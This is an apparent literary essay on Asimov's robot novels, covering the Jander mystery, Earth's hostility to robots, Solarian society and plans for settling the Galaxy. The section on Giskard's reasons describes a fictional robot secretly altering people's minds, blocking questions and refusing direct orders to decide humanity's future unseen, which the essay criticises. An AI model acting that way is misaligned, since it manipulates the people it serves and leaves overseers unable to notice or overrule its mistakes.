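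This settles the political dispute, but Baley doesn't believe it explains the breakdown. Fastolfe thinks an accidental failure was extremely unlikely, even with Amadiro's tests. Just before leaving for home, Baley sits under a tree in Fastolfe's garden with R. Giskard Reventlov, an older robot with an obviously mechanical body, and accuses him of causing the breakdown.

Giskard confesses at once. He can read and adjust minds, an ability that Vasilia accidentally gave him when she experimented on his programming as a girl. He learned from Fastolfe's mind how to disable Jander. Baley admits that he underestimated Giskard because he looked less human than Daneel, although a lifelike face is not evidence of a complex brain.

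### Giskard's reasons

Giskard explains himself in chapter 19. Asimov has him do so calmly, as if going through a calculation, and the argument has five main steps:

1. Aurorans live behind walls made of robots and long lives. They cannot see these walls, so they never try to get out.
2. Earth's people live behind real walls, and some of them always want to escape. They are therefore better suited to settling the Galaxy.
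3. Amadiro's humaniform robots would build the same comfortable, stagnant society on new worlds, so someone has to stop him.
4. Changing Amadiro's mind would mean altering deep and complicated intentions, which could damage his brain. Disabling Jander would avoid this.
5. Jander's loss would also give Fastolfe a reason to send for Baley, whose mind Giskard could then examine to check his view of Earth's people.

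To make sure Baley came, Giskard nudged Gladia to suggest him, Fastolfe to pass on the suggestion and the Chairman to agree. The plot summary in EBSCO, a library database, describes this as a secret mission to decide whether to help Earth's people settle space.

The First Law gives Giskard some support. It does not protect Jander, who is not human, and Giskard tries to avoid harming Amadiro. Eight billion people live in crowded Cities that depend on constant supplies, and many could suffer if they never leave. Gerrigel says in *The Caves of Steel* that a robot might kill one person to save two or more, although this would ruin its brain. A robot can therefore weigh the number of people it would save against the harm it would do.

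But Gerrigel seems to have an immediate danger in mind, whereas Giskard is guessing about future centuries. Giskard admits that he cannot see the future, that he has only a vague sense that laws of human behaviour exist, and that Baley is not typical of Earth's people, though he has seen in Baley's mind that there are others like him. He also destroyed Jander before he had examined any Earthman's mind, so Jander would have been lost even if Baley had disappointed him.

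The harm Giskard caused was definite. Gladia lost someone she loved, Fastolfe came close to disgrace, and Amadiro fell under suspicion for a death he had not caused. Giskard made Baley feel hopeless at times and pushed him to go outdoors so that he could study his reactions. Baley nearly died in a thunderstorm, although Giskard came to rescue him. All this is hard to reconcile with a rule against harming a human being. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Daneel and Giskard arrive at a law that ranks above the First and forbids robots to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

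Giskard also concludes that Earth's people should settle the new worlds without robots, which Daneel would have found very difficult to accept on Solaria. Giskard thinks the settlers will be better off managing by themselves, even though they will face dangers that robots could have saved them from. He respects their independence more than Daneel respected Baley's, but he makes this decision for them and they never find out.

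This secrecy is the most serious objection to what Giskard did, because if he has made a mistake, no one can notice it or overrule him. Gerrigel may be right that a robot cannot give a false answer, but Giskard avoids having to answer by stopping people from asking. Baley once meant to ask him whether he had known Jander, and Giskard removed the impulse. He would refuse to explain how his powers work even under a direct order, since he thinks the knowledge would do harm. He lets Baley remember their conversation but makes sure Baley will never want to repeat what was said.

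He can partly defend his secrecy by saying that his powers help him to protect people, who he expects would destroy him if they knew about them. He is probably right, and he does try to interfere as little as possible. However, he also criticises Aurorans for settling disputes quietly, before the public can argue about them, and admires Baley for not avoiding controversy, so by his own standard the future of the Galaxy should have been debated openly.

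Baley barely protests. A few minutes after learning that Giskard, a robot, can change people's minds, he asks it to see that nobody on Aurora troubles Gladia and that she accepts Gremionis.

### Whether the solution is fair

The Associated Press called the novel's mystery "impeccably constructed", a line the publisher printed at the front of the paperback. Dave Langford, reviewing the novel for *White Dwarf* in May 1984, admired its pacing and the gradual unravelling of the crime's pattern. Neither comment addresses the difficulty of a telepathic culprit.

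Asimov gives the reader clues that Giskard can read minds. When Baley panics as his spaceship lands on Aurora, Giskard reaches him first, although Daneel is in the cabin with him and Giskard is outside the door. Giskard also answers a question before Baley has asked it. Fastolfe keeps telling the legend of a mind-reading robot while insisting that such a robot is impossible. Baley half remembers the landing whenever he is falling asleep and forgets it when he wakes. Even Fastolfe's claim that he alone could have disabled Jander is true in a way, because Giskard took the method from his mind.

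The case against Amadiro is fair because it depends on who could have known a private fact, which a careful reader could work out. The case against Giskard is weaker, because the clues point to him only if the reader already accepts that a robot might be telepathic. The earlier novels suggest otherwise. In chapter 13 of *The Caves of Steel*, Baley asks Daneel whether he is telepathic, and Daneel says, "No. Of course not." Giskard can also make the detective forget evidence, which gives the author an excuse for any gap in the reasoning. This comes close to the kind of cheating Campbell had worried about. An attentive reader could reasonably suspect Giskard, but would have much more trouble ruling out everything else a mind-reading robot might have done.

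## What robots do to Earth, Solaria and Aurora

Giskard destroyed Jander because he thought that people who live among robots lose the will to explore. Readers can check this belief against three planets. Earth has few robots, and its people hate them. Solaria has about 10,000 robots for each person, and Aurora is somewhere in between.

### Why Earth's people hate robots

In chapter 1 of *The Caves of Steel*, Enderby lists the recent trouble: a fire at factories in Los Angeles, "R-smashing" in Berlin and riots in Shanghai. He suspects an organisation is behind it. But Earth's people hate robots for several reasons, which Asimov gives to different characters.

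Vince Barrett has the plainest reason to resent robots, since R. Sammy does the job he used to do. Simpson, the colleague who tells Baley about Barrett, would like to kick R. Sammy but is afraid of breaking a leg. Enderby expects robots to patrol the expressways next and then to replace detectives. He says this has been going on for twenty-five years, since the Spacers came.

Baley still has his job, but he dreads declassification, the loss of his official rank and the comforts that go with it. In chapter 2, he remembers that the City declassified his father, a nuclear physicist, after an accident at a power plant. The family moved into barracks, where his mother soon died. His father took to drink and died when Baley was eight, and Baley and his sisters went to an orphanage. Robots had no part in his father's declassification, but they make Baley's own more likely.

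The crowd that Daneel threatens in the shoe shop has a weaker grievance, as customers who refuse to let robot clerks serve them. They may sympathize somewhat with the clerks who used to work there, but they also seem to find the robots insulting.

Other people hate robots because they hate the Spacers, who have pressed Earth's governments to use robots. The Spacers make visitors from New York wash and have a medical examination before entering Spacetown. People in Berlin who are angry at the Spacers can do nothing about these rules or the Spacers' cruisers, so they may smash robots instead.

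The Medievalists' hostility to robots also comes from nostalgia. Enderby runs the city's police force and has lost less than almost anyone, yet he commits the worst act against robots in the book, while Barrett only asks for work. Enderby objects to modern life as a whole. Baley has little patience with this because he thinks people have always complained about new inventions, from gunpowder to the steam engine, and that in a thousand years they will be complaining about the positronic brain.

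Baley's wife Jessie seems to go to Medievalist meetings partly for the excitement. Her full name is Jezebel, and when she was young she enjoyed its hint of wickedness, until Baley told her that the biblical Jezebel had been a faithful wife. Francis Clousarr, a yeast worker who has been arrested for inciting a riot against robots, is more serious. He wants people to leave the Cities and go back to the soil, although Baley points out that eight billion people could not live that way.

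### Whether this is prejudice

According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* (2006), Asimov saw the fear of robots as ignorance and superstition, backed by the self-interest of the rich and powerful. This fits his 1983 introduction, where he wrote that the machines in the robot stories of his youth nearly always destroyed their makers. He disliked their moral that some knowledge is better left alone, and thought people should learn to handle dangerous inventions safely.

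"Prejudice" is the wrong word for Barrett's and Baley's sense of loss. Barrett knows exactly what he lost when R. Sammy took his job, and he is neither ignorant nor superstitious. Baley is also right to be afraid, because he has seen what declassification does to a family.

It fits better when people blame the robots themselves. R. Sammy did not choose to take Barrett's job, and even Enderby says that someone else put the robot in his department and he has to find a use for it. Much of the harm comes from the City's rules, which tie a person's food and housing to a job. If Barrett had kept his rank, he would still have missed his work, but he would not have been so desperate. Kicking R. Sammy would not change those rules or the policy that put the robot there. The shoe-shop customers come closest to simple prejudice, since they object to being served by robots at all.

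### The plan for a C/Fe culture

Fastolfe explains the policy to Baley in chapter 9. Spacers live for more than three centuries, limit their births, and have stopped settling new planets. People who expect to live so long have much to lose by taking risks. Fastolfe's group believes that the Spacer worlds are slowly declining and that Earth's people, who are numerous and short-lived, should begin a new wave of settlement.

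Fastolfe's group wants the settlers to build a C/Fe culture, named after the chemical symbols for carbon and iron. Carbon stands for human life and iron for robots, and Daneel says the slash gives neither priority. Humans and robots would be partners in this culture, whereas Earth's people reject robots and the Spacers depend on them.

People are reluctant to leave the Cities, which they find safe and familiar, so the reformers encourage Earth to bring robots into the Cities' economy. They intend the robots to displace workers such as Barrett, who then lose their rank, and they expect some of these workers to prefer a new planet to the barracks. Robots would go with them to help with the heavy work.

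The plan depends on people welcoming the machines that ruined them. Barrett has a good reason to leave New York but hardly any reason to want R. Sammy with him on another planet. After twenty-five years the policy has produced riots and no settlers. The reformers also chose who would suffer for it without asking those people. Fastolfe sincerely wants to help Earth, but he is also trying to save his own civilisation, and the policy puts Earth people out of work, not Spacers.

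By chapter 17 the Spacers are preparing to leave Earth. They now have a better idea, which is to persuade the Medievalists to settle an empty planet, where they could have the land and open air they already want. Daneel and Baley suggest this to Clousarr, and his reaction encourages Daneel. Fastolfe had earlier tried to convert Baley too, using a drug that made him more suggestible.

The new approach is more likely to work because it starts from something people want. It also makes the old one look needlessly cruel, since the Spacers did not have to put anyone out of work if nostalgia can persuade people to settle new planets.

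### Life on Solaria

Solaria has about 200 million robots and 20,000 people, or about 10,000 robots per person. Some plot summaries say 20,000 per person, probably because they confuse the ratio with the population. Aurora has the next highest ratio of any Spacer world, and Daneel tells Baley that it is only fifty to one.

The first Solarians came from Nexon, a nearby Spacer world, about three hundred years before the story. Nexon was becoming crowded by Spacer standards, and its rich built holiday homes on Solaria for the space. Their descendants live on enormous estates, alone or with a spouse. They talk to one another constantly, but almost always by "viewing", which means through three-dimensional images.

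Solarians have different manners for viewing than for meeting in person. In chapter 4, Gladia comes out of the shower and talks to Baley without clothes on. Baley is shocked, but Gladia sees nothing wrong because he is only viewing her. Anselmo Quemot, the planet's only sociologist, agrees to see Baley in person, but then tells him he feels "as though something slimy were about to touch me". Quemot leaves the room and finishes the interview by viewing.

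On Solaria, the authorities match married couples by their genes and strictly control the number of children. Milicia describes marriage and procreation there as "distasteful necessities". Doctors move each foetus to the birth centre early in pregnancy, and the child develops and grows up there. Parents do not normally know their children. Altim Thool, the doctor who treats Gladia, is unusual because he knows that she is his daughter and cares about her.

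Young children at the centre still like to be together, and the staff have to train them out of it. The training does not always last. Milicia notices that Gladia has a repressed interest in close contact with other people, and Gladia touches Baley's cheek when they part. Solarians seem to be born with much the same needs as other people.

### Quemot's defence of Solaria

Quemot defends Solarian society in chapter 10 of *The Naked Sun*. He says every earlier civilisation was a pyramid, in which a few people at the top enjoyed leisure because many below them worked. Making the lower layers richer did not end their resentment, since they still had less than those at the top. The citizens of ancient Sparta, for example, lived off the labour of the helots and had to be ready for them to revolt.

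On Solaria, robots have replaced the lower layers of society. They do all the work and the Three Laws prevent them from rebelling, so every human being can live at the top. Quemot considers this the first really new kind of society since people invented cities. He expects the same to happen on Aurora and even on Earth. Once an economy accepts robots, he says, they increase faster than people do, and laws can only slow the process. He believes the human population eventually falls and settles at a low level.

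Quemot's argument is serious, and the comparison with Earth strengthens it. Solaria has no one like Barrett, because nobody there needs a job to eat. Violent crime was almost unknown there until Delmarre's murder. If robots do not mind their work, Quemot has found a way for everyone to live like an aristocrat without making anyone a servant.

But everyone on Solaria can have a huge estate only because there are so few Solarians. Quemot's system has no room for Earth's eight billion people, and he does not say how they would become a few thousand. His prediction is also weak because he extends a trend from one very unusual planet and has no colleagues to point out his mistakes. Life at the top of the pyramid has not made everyone content either, since Leebig had everything Solaria could offer and still wanted to conquer other worlds.

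### Baley's report

Back on Earth, in chapter 18, Baley reports to Albert Minnim, an official at the Department of Justice who has asked him to look for weaknesses in Spacer society. Robots do nearly everything for which a Solarian might otherwise need another person, and Baley argues that people who do not need one another stop cooperating. He calls this lost cooperation "the tribe" and thinks it mattered more than fire, tools or farming because it made all of those possible.

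Next he argues that knowledge suffers when people work alone. Quemot is his best example. During their interview, Baley mentions the Teramin relationship, a formula that Earth's sociologists use to compare the inconveniences people suffer with the privileges they receive. Even Baley, a policeman, has heard of it, but Quemot hasn't, because he is trying to invent sociology by himself, with nobody to teach him or notice what he has missed. Baley says that robotics is the only science that flourishes on Solaria. Even there, the Solarians needed a detective from Earth to work out how someone had used robots to kill.

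Finally, young people are more willing to try new things, and a society whose members live for centuries has few of them. Baley concludes that the Spacers' robots, small populations and long lives look like strengths but will eventually lead them to take fewer risks, discover less and stop growing.

Baley also criticizes Earth, telling Minnim that its people have cut themselves off from the Galaxy, just as the Solarians have from one another. He compares the Cities to wombs and believes that people have to leave them.

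### How much the robots explain

The three worlds differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what the robots alone have done.

| | Earth | Solaria | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Few in the Cities, more on farms and in mines | About 10,000 per person | About 50 per person |
| Contact between people | Constant and crowded | Almost entirely by viewing | Ordinary visits and meetings |
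| Length of life | Much as today | Centuries | Centuries |
| Settling new planets | Stopped | Not attempted | Stopped, and in dispute |

Baley has good reason to say that Solarians do not need one another, but it is less clear that their robots caused their isolation. The settlers from Nexon came for the space, so they probably already liked privacy. Their estates then made visiting difficult, and the birth centre now teaches every child to dislike company. Robots made this life possible, since nobody could run such an estate alone, but people could have robots without adopting these customs.

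Aurora is the best evidence for this. An Auroran with fifty robots still visits friends, has love affairs and argues about politics in person. Quemot might reply that Aurora is at an earlier stage and will become like Solaria as it gets more robots. Asimov does not rule this out in the three novels, but Baley cannot prove it from what he sees.

Scientific cooperation has weakened on Aurora. In *The Robots of Dawn*, Fastolfe explains that Auroran scientists tend to work alone and keep their results to themselves because someone with centuries to live has time to solve a large problem without help and take all the credit. Fastolfe himself refuses to share the design of humaniform robots. His explanation depends on long life, so it would apply even on a planet without robots.

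Earth is the hardest case for Baley's argument. Its people must cooperate to survive in the Cities, and few of them own a robot. According to his theory they should be exploring, but they are afraid to go outdoors. The Spacers have also closed their planets to them, so fear is only part of the reason. Still, Earth shows that a society can stop growing even when robots aren't the cause.

Settlers from Earth also used robots when they founded the Spacer worlds, and the robots did not stop them from taking risks then. The evidence supports a more modest claim than Baley's: people who are safe and comfortable have little reason to leave, whether their comfort comes from robots or from the walls of a City.

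### Who should settle the Galaxy

The politicians in *The Robots of Dawn* disagree about who should settle new planets. Fastolfe believes all human beings have a right to do so, and he wants Earth's people to take part. Amadiro and his Robotics Institute want Aurora to do it alone. Since few Aurorans would accept years of hardship, Amadiro proposes to send humaniform robots first to prepare each planet, build houses and set up a working society. Aurorans would move in when everything was ready. Amadiro wants the robots to look and live like people so that the worlds they build will suit human beings.

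Amadiro's plan has advantages. Nobody would die in an accident on an unknown planet or go hungry after a bad harvest. If the purpose of settlement is to give people pleasant new homes, sending robots ahead makes sense.

Fastolfe wants settlement to renew human society. The plan would not achieve this, because the settlers would arrive without having solved any problems for themselves. It is also unclear why many of them would go, since they could have the same comforts at home. Earth's people have a stronger reason to leave, because a new planet would offer them room and freedom they have never had.

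Amadiro's defeat gives Earth a share in the Galaxy, but it does not bring back the plan for a C/Fe culture, in which settlers and robots would work as partners. The Spacer reformers hope for this in the 1954 novel, but by the end of the 1983 novel Giskard has decided that the settlers should settle the Galaxy without robots. Only Baley and Daneel have tried such a partnership, and theirs works fairly well.

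### How readers have taken the three worlds

Groff Conklin, reviewing *The Caves of Steel* in *Galaxy* in July 1954, was impressed by the society as well as the robots. He described Asimov's Earth as a "technology-mad, bureaucratically tethered world of tomorrow". "Bureaucratically tethered" is especially apt, because Baley worries about his rating at least as often as about machines. Villiers Gerson, in *The New York Times*, also thought Asimov had worked out the background convincingly.

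Fans also studied these societies. In *The Next Seventy Thousand Years of Society*, Graehugel (1966) presented a "sociological survey" of Asimov's future history, with separate parts on *The Caves of Steel* and *The Naked Sun*.

Many readers took the enclosed Cities for a warning, which surprised Asimov. He liked enclosed spaces, and in *Nightfall and Other Stories* (1969) he recalled that when people asked how he could have imagined such a nightmarish situation, he would answer, "What nightmarish situation?" This may explain why Baley's New York is much more inviting than its rationing and barracks suggest. Asimov gives Baley good reasons to leave the City but also understands why he wants to stay.
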